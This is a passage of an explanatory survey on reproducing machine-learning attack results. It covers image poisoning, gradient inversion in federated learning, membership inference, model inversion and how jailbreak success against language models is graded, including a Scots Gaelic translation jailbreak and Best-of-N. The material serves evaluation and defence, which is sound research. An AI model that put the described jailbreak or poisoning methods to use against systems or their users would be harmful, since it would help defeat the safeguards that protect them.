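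The team also created a standard test in which the model trains from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a budget of 8/255. Five of the six attacks they tried succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, averaged over three architectures. The sixth, a newer attack called Witches' Brew, succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had access to. It succeeded in 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

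Changing the dataset can make an attack stronger. Bullseye Polytope, an improved version of the convex polytope attack, had an average success rate of 2.3% in the CIFAR-10 test but 44% on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. The attacker altered only 250 of those images (0.25%), but they all came from one class of 500. Half the class was therefore poisoned, compared with a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10. This may explain the higher success rate, but the architecture was also different and there were only 25 trials.

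Poisoning can still work when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. With 250 poisoned images in a training set of 2,500, feature collision succeeded 17% of the time against unfamiliar architectures. This rose to 69% when the attacker made the images using several networks at once. A tenth of the data is a lot to poison, but the comparison shows how much effectiveness an attack can regain when someone adapts it to the new setting.

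### Reconstructing images from gradients

To recover an image from the gradient that a client, such as a hospital, sends in federated learning, the attacker starts with random noise x. The attacker calculates the gradient that x would produce and keeps adjusting x until the two gradients match. A widely used version by Geiping and colleagues minimises

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x\*)) + α · TV(x)

where x\* is the private image and cos measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. TV, or total variation, is large when neighbouring pixels differ, so it favours smooth images over noisy ones.

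Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the code for this attack gave the attacker information that a server might not have: the labels and batch-normalisation statistics of the private images. A batch-normalisation layer rescales the values passing through it, using their mean and variance over the current batch during training and a running average afterwards. With the private batch's exact mean and variance, the attacker can process a guess in the same way as the client processed the real images.

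They repeated the attack on 50 CIFAR-10 images without those statistics but still with the labels. They scored the results with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is lower for better reconstructions.

| Images per batch | Statistics | Average LPIPS | Best LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Known | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 16 | Unknown | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 32 | Known | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 32 | Unknown | 0.48 | 0.29 |

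The average quality of the reconstructions fell only slightly, but the quality of the best ones fell more. With a single, larger ImageNet photograph, the attacker could no longer recover anything recognisable. The drop in quality therefore depends on the kind of image as well as on the missing statistics.

On CIFAR-10, batch size mattered more than whether the statistics were hidden. With both advantages, the average LPIPS was 0.19 for one image at a time and 0.45 for a batch of 16. The paper reports both this 0.45 and the 0.41 in the table for what should be the same measurement. Using 0.45 as the baseline would halve the effect of hiding the statistics.

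Whether an attacker needs to be given the labels depends on the dataset. The gradient of a single image reveals its label, and the gradient of a batch can reveal which labels are present, but not how many images share each one. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images must contain repeats because there are only ten classes, whereas 16 images drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes have an 89% chance of all having different labels. For batches of this size, assuming that the attacker knows the labels is therefore usually harmless on ImageNet but always matters on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues show visibly worse reconstructions of a 16-image CIFAR-10 batch when the attacker has to guess the labels.

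### What newer reconstruction tests add

Hiding the batch statistics helps only if an attacker can't work them out from what the client sends. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) treats any statistics that the client and server exchange as available to an attacker. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the exact values from running averages. With a common default setting, a layer's new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's mean. If the server sent out an average of 2.0 and the client returned 2.3, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. This works when the client has trained for a single step and the attacker knows the 10% setting.

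Even with this stronger attack, a small change in architecture could prevent reconstruction. Valadi and colleagues tested two forms of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width, one that normalises values before each convolution and one that normalises them afterwards. They recovered recognisable content from the first but nothing meaningful from the second. A paper that names only "ResNet-18" therefore doesn't give enough detail for a reproduction.

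The second form became vulnerable when the client calculated gradients in inference mode, which uses the stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. Someone who forgets to switch a model back to training mode could see the attack succeed and get a result that doesn't apply to normal training.

SSIM, the usual similarity score, didn't separate these cases well. It equals 1 for identical images. An older version of the attack scored 0.030 on the vulnerable network, while the strongest version scored 0.041 on the resistant one despite producing nothing recognisable. Valadi and colleagues therefore judged success partly by eye, and another team might judge it differently.

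They also tested three object detectors, one image at a time. None leaked a recognisable image during normal training. One, YOLOv8-nano, leaked faint outlines in inference mode, but only when the attack used 64-bit arithmetic. The quantity the attack minimises differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic lost that difference, so a reproduction using it would have made the model look safe.

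Adapting a network to smaller images can also create a vulnerability. ImageNet networks often shrink an image in their first layers, so researchers reduce this shrinking before using them on CIFAR-10's small images. A reconstruction attack recovered CIFAR-10 images accurately from the adapted SwinV2-T network, but recovered only traces of colour from the standard version on ImageNet. A result for SwinV2-T on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor guide to how vulnerable SwinV2-T is as most people use it.

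A failed reconstruction may also mean that the search got stuck. Valadi and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation but requires the true image. It moves from noise towards that image in small steps and checks whether each step improves the gradient match more than ten random steps of the same size. If random steps often do better, the gradient gives the attacker little guidance. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a reconstruction, since two networks passed but still resisted the attack.

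They conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-optimised image models, even from a single image. That seems reasonable for the attacker they studied, a server that follows the rules and has no prior knowledge of what the private images look like. They note that GradViT, an attack that has such knowledge, reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers. Most of the team also works at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so an independent test would be valuable.

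Other recent work still assumes a well-informed attacker. *CENSOR* (2025) tests a defence against five reconstruction attacks. It lists known batch statistics among the attacks' assumptions and uses one image per batch because this favours the attacker. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but the success rates shouldn't be read as estimates for an ordinary deployment.

### The choice of requests in a jailbreak test

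For language models, the set of harmful requests serves as the dataset. JailbreakBench contains 100 requests, including 55 new ones written for the benchmark and 18 from AdvBench, an older public collection. One attack on Vicuna succeeded on 58% of the new requests and 83% of those from AdvBench.

The model, attack and grading method were the same, so the requests alone caused the 25-point gap. If a paper reported 83% on AdvBench and someone got 58% on new requests, the difference wouldn't be evidence of a bug or a safer model. A test set with equal numbers of requests from each source would give about 71%.

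The gap is also uncertain because the AdvBench group is small. The 83% is 15 successes out of 18, and three fewer would have made it 67%. Even if the gap is real, these figures don't explain it. The AdvBench requests might be milder, or might cover subjects on which Vicuna refuses less often.

A useful control is to send every request without the attack as well. If the model already answers 20% of one set and 5% of another, part of the gap between their attack success rates doesn't come from the jailbreak. The researcher should report the rates with and without the attack for each source, along with the number of requests. Different request sets may also explain some of the wide range of published results for GCG on one version of Llama-2, though graders can also judge the same response differently.

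### Removing one advantage at a time

A reproduction can separate these influences by treating the original setting as a list of things that helped the attacker.

1. **Write the list from the code as well as the paper.** Include conveniences that nobody described as part of the attack, such as known labels, a surrogate with the same training recipe, or a target model trained without augmentation.
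2. **Reproduce the original result as a baseline.**
3. **Remove one item, record the result and put the item back.** Then do the same with the next one.
4. **Adapt the attack after each removal.** When Huang and colleagues hid the batch statistics, simply substituting the overall averages gave poor reconstructions. Estimating the missing values during the attack worked much better on small images. Report the result before and after adapting, and check that the search has enough steps and restarts.
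5. **Remove everything at once, then restore one item at a time.** This shows which advantages matter in the new setting.
6. **Publish every row.** Include changes that made no difference or helped the attacker, and give the number of trials.

The fifth step is necessary because the losses from separate changes can't be added together. In the poisoning experiments, four separate changes reduced feature collision's success rate by 41, 88, 85 and 76 points, a total of 290 points for an attack that started at 92%. Removing one item shows whether the attack depends on it, but not what share of the original success it was responsible for.

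The figures below are invented. They describe an evasion attack that a researcher wants to move from ordinary photographs to hospital scans.

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original setting | 90% |
| Surrogate with a different architecture | 75% |
| Robust target model | 12% |
| Hospital scans | 82% |
| All three changes | 4% |
| All three changes, but with a robust surrogate | 19% |

The full table shows that the hospital scans alone lowered the attack's success rate by eight points and that most of the loss came from the robust target. It also shows that an attacker with a better surrogate could succeed almost five times as often. A paper that reported only the 4% might suggest that the attack doesn't work on hospital scans.

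## Deciding whether two results really differ

A reproduction rarely gives exactly the published percentage, so whoever runs it must decide whether the two results really differ. Suppose an evasion attack fools a model on 50% of 1,000 images. Another 1,000 images from the same source could easily give 48% or 52%, even if nothing else changed.

For a success rate p measured on n inputs, the 95% interval is roughly

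p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In this example, the interval is 50% plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. If the paper and the reproduction used separate sets of 1,000 images, the interval for the difference between their results is about plus or minus 4.4 points.

Checking only whether the two intervals overlap can hide a real difference. Results of 50% and 55% have overlapping intervals (about 47% to 53% and 52% to 58%), but the difference between them is 5 points, give or take 4.4, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

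If both attacks ran on the same images, a smaller gap can be convincing. Suppose the original code succeeds on 500 of 1,000 images and the new code on 460, with 450 images in common. Then only the original succeeds on 50 images, and only the new code succeeds on 10. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 4 percentage points, plus or minus about 1.5. If the two sets of images were treated as unrelated, the margin would be 4.4 points and the difference would look like noise. The paired calculation needs the result for each image, so it is worth saving those as well as the total.

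Jailbreak tests usually have fewer inputs. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) calculate that an average score over their 313 prompts is accurate to within 4.6 points in the worst case, with 90% confidence. At the usual 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5 points, and with only 100 requests it rises to about 10 points for a success rate near 50%. A fixed tolerance, such as the 5% that Olszewski and colleagues used in their survey, does not account for sample size.

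### When the threshold allows no false positives

Even in a membership inference test with 50,000 records, the result at a very low false positive rate (FPR) can depend on a single record. If 25,000 of the records are non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false positives, but an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25, which in practice means none. The threshold must then be above the highest non-member score, so one unusual photograph can determine how many members the attack finds.

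Jebreel and colleagues' 2026 tests of LiRA on CIFAR-10 show this effect. Across the 256 baseline models, the TPR averaged 10.27% with a standard deviation of 0.56 points at an FPR of 0.1%, and 3.96% with a standard deviation of 1.06 points at an FPR of 0.001%. Someone who attacks a single model at the stricter setting could therefore get 3% or 5% without making a mistake.

The usual formula would miss most of this variation because it treats the threshold as fixed. For a TPR of 3.96% on 25,000 members, it gives a standard error of 0.12 points, but the measured spread is almost nine times as large.

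It's also hard to confirm that an attack's FPR is as low as 0.001%. When no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n. So if a fixed threshold produces no false positives on 25,000 fresh non-members, the true FPR could still be as high as about 0.012%, or 12 times the stated rate. Bringing that limit down to 0.001% would take about 300,000 non-members with no false positives.

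### Who sets the threshold

Most papers set the threshold as an auditor would, using the target model's own scores and the true membership labels, which gives the best-case result for the attack. An outside attacker has to set the threshold using shadow models, and it may not work as well on the target.

Jebreel and colleagues compared the two methods. For the outsider's version, they took the median of the thresholds that the other 255 models would need. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations across models, for LiRA using separate and shared variances at a stated FPR of 0.001%.

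| Recipe and variance | TPR, target's labels | TPR, shadow models | FPR reached, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, separate | 3.96 ± 1.06% | 3.99 ± 0.16% | 0.002 ± 0.003% |
| Regularised, separate | 0.25 ± 0.20% | 0.22 ± 0.48% | 0.033 ± 0.466% |
| Regularised, shared | 0.69 ± 0.35% | 0.64 ± 0.10% | 0.002 ± 0.003% |
| Transfer learning, separate | 0.07 ± 0.06% | 0.08 ± 0.05% | 0.017 ± 0.045% |
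| Transfer learning, shared | 0.09 ± 0.06% | 0.08 ± 0.02% | 0.002 ± 0.003% |

The average TPRs are nearly the same whether the threshold is set with the target's labels or with shadow models, but the FPRs differ. Thresholds set with the target's labels allowed no false positives, so every model had an FPR of exactly zero. With thresholds from shadow models, the regularised models had an average FPR of 0.033%, 33 times the stated rate.

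That average may be misleading, because the standard deviation is 14 times as large. Both figures could come from one model with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 others near 0.004%. If so, the threshold worked well on almost every model and failed badly on one. The median, or the full list of values, would show whether this happened.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that thresholds transfer poorly between models that generalise well. In this table, they transfer poorly with separate variances but not with a shared one. The shared variance stayed at 0.002% under both of the stronger recipes and found at least as many members, so a sensible attacker would use it on such models.

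Thresholds vary less between models at higher FPRs. Among the 256 regularised models, half had a threshold more than 27% from the median at an FPR of 0.001%, and more than 7.5% from it at 0.1%. On the baseline models at 0.1%, the two methods gave almost identical TPRs of 10.27% and 10.25%, so the choice of method can't explain a large gap between two results for an overfitted model at that rate.

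### How common members are

Precision depends on the prior, which is the share of members among the records the attacker tests. Jebreel and colleagues calculate it as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the prior. For their CIFAR-10 baseline, the TPR was 10.27% and the FPR was 0.098%. Suppose the attacker tests 100,000 records.

If half of 100,000 examples are members, the attack correctly flags about 5,135 of the 50,000 members and wrongly flags 49 of the 50,000 non-members, so its precision is 99%. If only 1% are members, it flags about 103 of the 1,000 members and 97 of the 99,000 non-members, so its precision is 51%.

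Regularisation makes the prior matter even more. The next table uses thresholds from shadow models at a stated FPR of 0.1%, with separate variances. Precision is averaged over the 256 models.

| CIFAR-10 recipe | TPR | FPR reached | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.25% | 0.101% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Regularised | 2.83% | 0.189% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
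| Transfer learning | 0.56% | 0.112% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

Jebreel and colleagues argue for priors of 10% or less, because a training set is usually a small part of a larger population. That seems right for an attacker who tests people at random. But an attacker who knows that a patient attended the hospital that built the model may start with a much higher prior. It's best to publish the TPR and FPR, so readers can calculate the precision for whatever prior they think applies.

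An attack with low precision can still do harm. If the prior is 1% and the precision is 51%, a flagged person is about 51 times as likely to be a member as someone chosen at random. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such a result could be used to single people out for further investigation, although it would be poor evidence against any one of them.

A single false positive can make precision hard to reproduce. On the regularised models, LiRA with a shared variance found about 159 of 25,000 members at the 0.001% setting. With no false positives, its precision is 100% whatever share of records are members. If 1% are members, one false positive lowers it to 62%. A published precision of 100% may therefore mean only that the test had too few non-members to produce a false positive.

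The order of averaging can also change the result. For the regularised models with separate variances at 0.001%, the published precision is 66.5% at a 1% prior, but putting the average TPR and FPR into the formula gives only 6.4%. Both calculations are valid. The published figure is the average of each model's precision, whereas one model with many false positives can dominate the figure calculated from average rates. Someone who checked the published figure with the formula could easily think it was wrong.

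### When the total reproduces but the names don't

Two runs of an attack can have the same true positive rate (TPR) but identify different members. Suppose each run flags 100 of a model's 1,000 members, so both have a TPR of 10%. If only 67 members are flagged by both runs, the second run misses 33 of the 100 that the first run found.

The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of records on both lists by the number on at least one of them. Here it is 67/133, or about 50%. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard index of 50% means that they share two-thirds of their records rather than half.

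Jebreel and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. Each run included 256 models, and every image was in the training set of 128 of them. An image went on a run's list if the attack correctly flagged it as training data for at least one of those 128 models.

| Stated FPR | Jaccard index, pairs of runs | Jaccard index, all 12 runs | Images on all 12 lists | Images on at least one list |
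|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 49.8% | 7.6% | 367 | 4,833 |
| 0.1% | 52.1% | 15.2% | 2,748 | 18,132 |

The lists in each pair overlap far more than they would by chance. At 0.001%, a typical list had about 1,550 of the 50,000 images. Two random lists of that length would share about 48 images, but the actual pairs shared 954 on average.

The figure for all 12 runs is lower partly because each extra run can remove images from the shared group and add images to the combined one, but can't do the reverse. A study with three runs will therefore usually report higher agreement than a study with 12, so two such figures are comparable only if they cover the same number of runs.

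The index is also easy to misread, because it is a share of the images flagged in at least one run, not of a single run's list. When Jebreel and colleagues combined 16 runs that included four variations in training, the index fell to 2.5%, or 152 of 6,060 images. They wrote that more than 97% of the images flagged in any single run weren't consistently found in the others, but a single run's list is much shorter than 6,060. In the 12 identical runs, the 367 images on every list made up 7.6% of the combined total but about 24% of a typical list.

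The ranking of images was more stable than the lists. The researchers ranked all 50,000 images by how well LiRA could separate models trained with an image from models trained without it. The rank correlation between pairs of runs averaged 83.5%. Of the 500 most exposed images (the top 1%) in one run, about 330 were also in the top 500 of another. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in some run stayed in the top 6%.

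When an image's score is near the threshold, a small change in the score can switch its label from "member" to "non-member" or the reverse. Switches in the two directions roughly cancel in the total, so a reproduction can match the original total even when the individual labels differ.

Jebreel and colleagues recommend using LiRA to rank records instead of relying on one run's list. Taking the top 2.24% of images in each run gave 368 that appeared in every run, almost as many as the threshold gave, but only 2,280 that appeared in at least one. The threshold isn't the only difference, though, because the ranking uses the median over many models, while one unusual model out of 128 is enough to put an image on a threshold list. In a version that excluded any image with a false positive, requiring more models to agree raised the overlap across 12 runs only from 1.9% to about 3.2%, so single unusual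 models don't seem to explain most of the disagreement.

### Whether the model or the attack changed

Those 12 runs retrained every model, so they can't show whether the attack was unreliable or the images were more exposed in some models than in others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, separated these two explanations by keeping the target model fixed and rebuilding only the attack. They tested seven attacks, six times each, on five datasets.

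The average Jaccard index between two versions of the same attack was below 40% for every attack except a simple loss threshold. The loss threshold always gives the same answer because it involves no randomness, but that doesn't make it a good attack at a low false positive rate.

These tests used an FPR of 10%, which Wang and colleagues write as 0.1. Jebreel and colleagues cite the result as if it applied to an FPR of 0.1%. Anyone trying to reproduce the overlap should use the original 10%.

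Most of the disagreement came from how the attacker divided and shuffled the data for the shadow models. Starting those models from different random weights changed the index by no more than 0.05. Using more shadow models increased agreement only slightly. Agreement was highest on CIFAR-100, where the target models overfitted most, probably because more members were easy to identify.

Different attacks overlapped even less in the members they found. Wang and colleagues pooled six versions of each attack and compared the members found by at least one version. The overlap between two attacks was generally below 40%. For members found by all six versions, it was generally below 10%. A reproduction that replaces the original attack with a seemingly similar one may therefore match its TPR while exposing mostly different people.

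Pooling several versions of an attack finds more members but also includes their false positives. When each version had an FPR of 1%, some pooled attacks found about five times as many members as a single version, but their combined FPR was above 1%. The researchers' combined attack gives a fairer result because it held the FPR at 0.1%. It raised the TPR on CIFAR-10 by a factor of five, so a record that one attack misses may still be exposed.

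Some of a record's risk does seem to belong to the record itself. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked this out for linear regression, where the mathematics is exact. They calculated how much lower the loss on a record is when the model has trained on it. For a large training set, the expected difference is about

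2ε²h / (n − p)

Here n is the number of training records and p is the number of features. ε is the record's distance from the true trend, and h measures how unusual its features are. A record with three times the ε and twice the h of another has 18 times the expected difference. A record's ε and h stay the same when someone retrains the model on other data from the same population.

This fits the seed experiment fairly well. If risk depends partly on lasting features of a record, the overall ranking should be stable, while many of the cases near the threshold depend on chance. But the formula applies only to linear regression. For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues use an approximation based on the last layer. It identified the most exposed records better than loss or gradient size did.

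### When another model decides what counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds or fails by a fixed rule, but deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded requires judging whether the answer is harmful. Researchers usually use software to make that judgment. Two people can send the same prompts to the same model, get the same answers, and still report different success rates because their software judges the answers differently.

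Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, which the original paper claimed had a 43% success rate against GPT-4. When they read the full answers, they found that most were too vague or incoherent to help an attacker.

They then compared nine automated graders with people. Five people rated each of 1,361 answers for harm, and the researchers used the median rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers came from four models and 17 jailbreaks. The table shows seven of the graders, and its last column compares each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking, using answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

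| Grader | Average bias | Average error | Average error on harmful answers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| PAIR | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |
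| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |

The simplest grader looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any answer without one as a success. It overscored answers by almost half the scale, and its ranking of the jailbreaks was somewhat negatively correlated with the human ranking. A reproduction that used a stricter grader instead could report a far lower success rate for the same answers.

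StrongREJECT scores a refusal as 0. Otherwise, it averages two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is. The researchers designed both the grader and the human ratings around usefulness to an attacker, which may have favored their grader. HarmBench, made by another team, did nearly as well, so the main finding doesn't depend on trusting StrongREJECT.

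Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, which helps explain why the older graders gave such high scores. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, so an attack can prevent a refusal without giving the attacker anything useful.

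A grader can look accurate because successes are rare. The moderation tool's average error was slightly lower than PAIR's, even though it missed most of the harm in the harmful answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes the same problem with agreement between two graders. Suppose each flags 10 of 1,000 answers, but they flag only two of the same ones. They agree on 98.4% of the answers, almost all of them harmless, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.19.

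Even the same grader can give two success rates if the cut-off changes. That study counts any StrongREJECT score above 0 as a safety failure, but it also has a stricter cut-off of 0.5. An answer that scores 0.25 is a successful attack only under the first rule.

### How a grader can reverse a comparison

If α is the true success rate, a grader reports

α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

where the two rates now describe the grader's own errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these errors can differ between attacks, and that this can reverse their order. In the invented example below, the grader is easily fooled by the long, rambling answers that attack B produces.

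| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Successes the grader recognises | 90% | 90% |
| Failures the grader counts as successes | 5% | 40% |
| Reported success rate | 47.5% | 60% |

Testing more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sampling error from systematic error, and argues that published comparisons of jailbreaks often ignore systematic error. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers from each attack. If the sample gives the grader's error rates, solving the formula for α recovers the true success rates.

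Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing rates that count different things, like a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The number of attempts causes the same problem in jailbreak papers, because language models often answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

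*The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore includes the number of repeated evaluations in the definition of the attack success rate. A stricter requirement can sharply lower the rate even though the attack is the same. The jailbreaks it tests include Best-of-N, which tries many versions of a prompt, so the number of attempts is part of this attack's method as well as its scoring.

### Classifiers that grade reconstructed faces

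A similar problem affects model inversion, a reconstruction attack that uses a trained model to recover what its training data looked like. Given a face-recognition model, the attacker searches for an image that the model classifies with high confidence as a particular person. Researchers usually grade the image with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the first model, and count the attack as successful if that classifier assigns it to the same person.

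In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that didn't look like the intended person and gave them to three such classifiers. The classifiers accepted 89%, 74% and 98% of these failures as successes. As a control, the researchers paired photographs of unrelated people with randomly chosen names, and the classifiers accepted fewer than 1% of these pairs.

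This is probably because the attack finds patterns that the target model associates with the person, even if a human wouldn't recognise a face in them. A second classifier trained on the same data for the same task often relies on the same patterns. Evasion attacks transfer between similar models for much the same reason.

With so many false positives, the reported success rate is a poor measure of the true one. Suppose a classifier accepts every good reconstruction and 89% of the bad ones. A reported rate of 90% would mean only about 9% of the reconstructions were good, while 95% would mean about 54% were. A five-point gap between two papers could therefore reflect a 45-point difference in the share of good reconstructions.

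Ho and colleagues propose using a multimodal language model as the grader, since it wasn't trained to recognise the same set of people as the target. They used it to reassess 27 attack set-ups and found high false-positive rates throughout. Their argument for a grader unlike the target is convincing, but the new grader is still a model, so a reproduction should check a sample of its decisions against human judgement, as Souly and colleagues did for text.

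### The order of checks

Statistical tests come last here, because a significant difference between two mismatched measurements doesn't show that the attack behaved differently.

1. **Same measure.** Calculate both results from the saved scores or counts if they are available. For jailbreaks, match the number of attempts as well as the rule for combining them.
2. **Same threshold rule.** Find out whether the original threshold came from the target's labels or from shadow models. With shadow models, compare the FPRs the attacks reached, because the stated ones may be wrong.
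3. **Same prior.** Convert both precisions to the same share of members, or compare the TPRs and FPRs directly.
4. **Same grader.** Run one fixed version of the grader on both sets of saved answers or images. Souly and colleagues released a grader that runs on a local computer, which avoids the risk that a provider will change it.
5. **Several seeds.** First rebuild the attack against one fixed target, then retrain the target too. This shows how much of the variation comes from each. If the paper makes claims about particular records, report the overlap between runs as well as the average.
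6. **Intervals.** Use the variation between runs as well as the number of inputs, and remember that the published figure may come from a single run.

A single published result can fall outside the confidence interval for a reproduction's average and still be consistent with the reproduction. Suppose five runs of a reproduction give 49%, 52%, 55%, 58% and 61%, and the paper reports 65% from one run. The five runs average 55%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 61%. That interval is for the average of many runs, and single runs vary more. If the original runs varied as much as these, a single new run would usually fall between 41% and 69%, a range that includes the published 65%.

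## Reproducibility standards for attack papers

People who fail to reproduce an attack often find that the paper left out something they needed, such as the target model's training loss or the rule for setting the threshold. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several standards to prevent such omissions, most of them voluntary. Some make it easier to repeat an experiment exactly, while others call for a more realistic experiment, which will often give a different result.

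### The 2019 checklist for evasion attacks

In their 2019 guidelines for testing defences, Carlini and colleagues included a checklist based on past failures. For each item, they knew of several flawed evaluations in which that check would have revealed the mistake. Besides the tests for step counts, budgets and hidden gradients, the main items are:

- **State the threat model.** This means the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Without it, no experiment can contradict the paper's claim. It also limits what a reproduction can refute. If a defence claims to resist changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, an attack that exceeds this limit doesn't disprove the claim.
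- **Release the code and the exact model tested.** This prevents mismatches caused by missing settings or a badly retrained target. One team that re-examined defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rewriting them as attacking them.
- **Report all the attack's settings and how they were chosen.** Carlini and colleagues warn that some settings can change the success rate by an order of magnitude.
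- **Try a new attack on a model that it should break.** If it fails there too, the attack code probably has a bug.
- **Combine attacks image by image.** Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly and two attacks each fool it on 40 of them. Its robust accuracy is 60% if they are the same 40 images, but only 20% if the two sets don't overlap. The separate success rates don't distinguish these cases.
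- **Compare with corrected results.** If later work cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should use 80%.

Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019, including Madry's, didn't satisfy all of them. A missed item is therefore a reason to examine a paper more closely, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

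The checklist also takes a lot of work to apply. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, reports that Cinà and Pintor said at a 2022 seminar that such recommendations were hard to follow systematically because of a lack of automatic testing and debugging tools. Pintor's automated tests for failed attacks cover part of the checklist, but a program can't easily decide whether a threat model makes sense.

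### Shared models and leaderboards

A shared leaderboard removes some of these choices. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranked image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets. It evaluated more than 120 models and offered over 80 for download through a common library.

The model downloads are especially useful for reproduction because they let two people attack exactly the same model. If new attack code leaves a model with 50% robust accuracy and the leaderboard lists 44% for the same attack, budget and test images, the cause must be the new code or its settings.

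A fixed attack can also favour defences that block it. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, especially for models where AutoAttack displays a warning that its result may be too high. A model's high rank still shows only that nobody has submitted a more successful attack.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's usual budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors can spot almost all of the altered images. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases.

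The detection result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade a detector. Once a developer adds a detector, it is part of the defence, so a fair test would let the attacker design images that fool both the detector and the classifier. But the objection is a good reason not to treat a leaderboard score as an estimate of real-world risk. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well, but defend them as a minimum test, since a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

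### Testing the most exposed records

For membership inference, the 2021 LiRA paper made the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate the usual measure. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that this measure can still hide the risk to the most vulnerable people, because it averages over all members. They imagine a "name and shame" defence that announces whether one particular person was in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test with 25,000 members, exposing that person adds only 0.004 percentage points to the true-positive rate, so the defence would look almost perfectly private, and adding more members would make it look even better.

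They found a similar problem in real data. Using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, they calculated LiRA's TPR separately for each image at an FPR of 0.1%. It was 99.9% for the most exposed image, whereas the usual calculation over all the images gave about 4%. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, or a boat on land.

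Few researchers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues recommend using canaries, records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. They gave 500 images random wrong labels and put each image in the training data of 32 of the 64 models they trained. This produced 32,000 guesses, half about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed 16 false positives. LiRA's TPR was close to 99.9% on these canaries. It was 63% on the 500 most exposed natural images, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

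Canaries shouldn't resemble each other too closely. If a researcher adds hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land and no longer has to memorise each one.

The attack and the canaries also have to suit the defence. The defence HAMP randomises the model's confidence but preserves the order of its predicted classes, so an attack that relies on confidence may fail against it, while one that uses only the predicted label can still work. Mislabelled canaries are a poor test of a model that learns mainly from unlabelled images, because most of its training ignores the labels.

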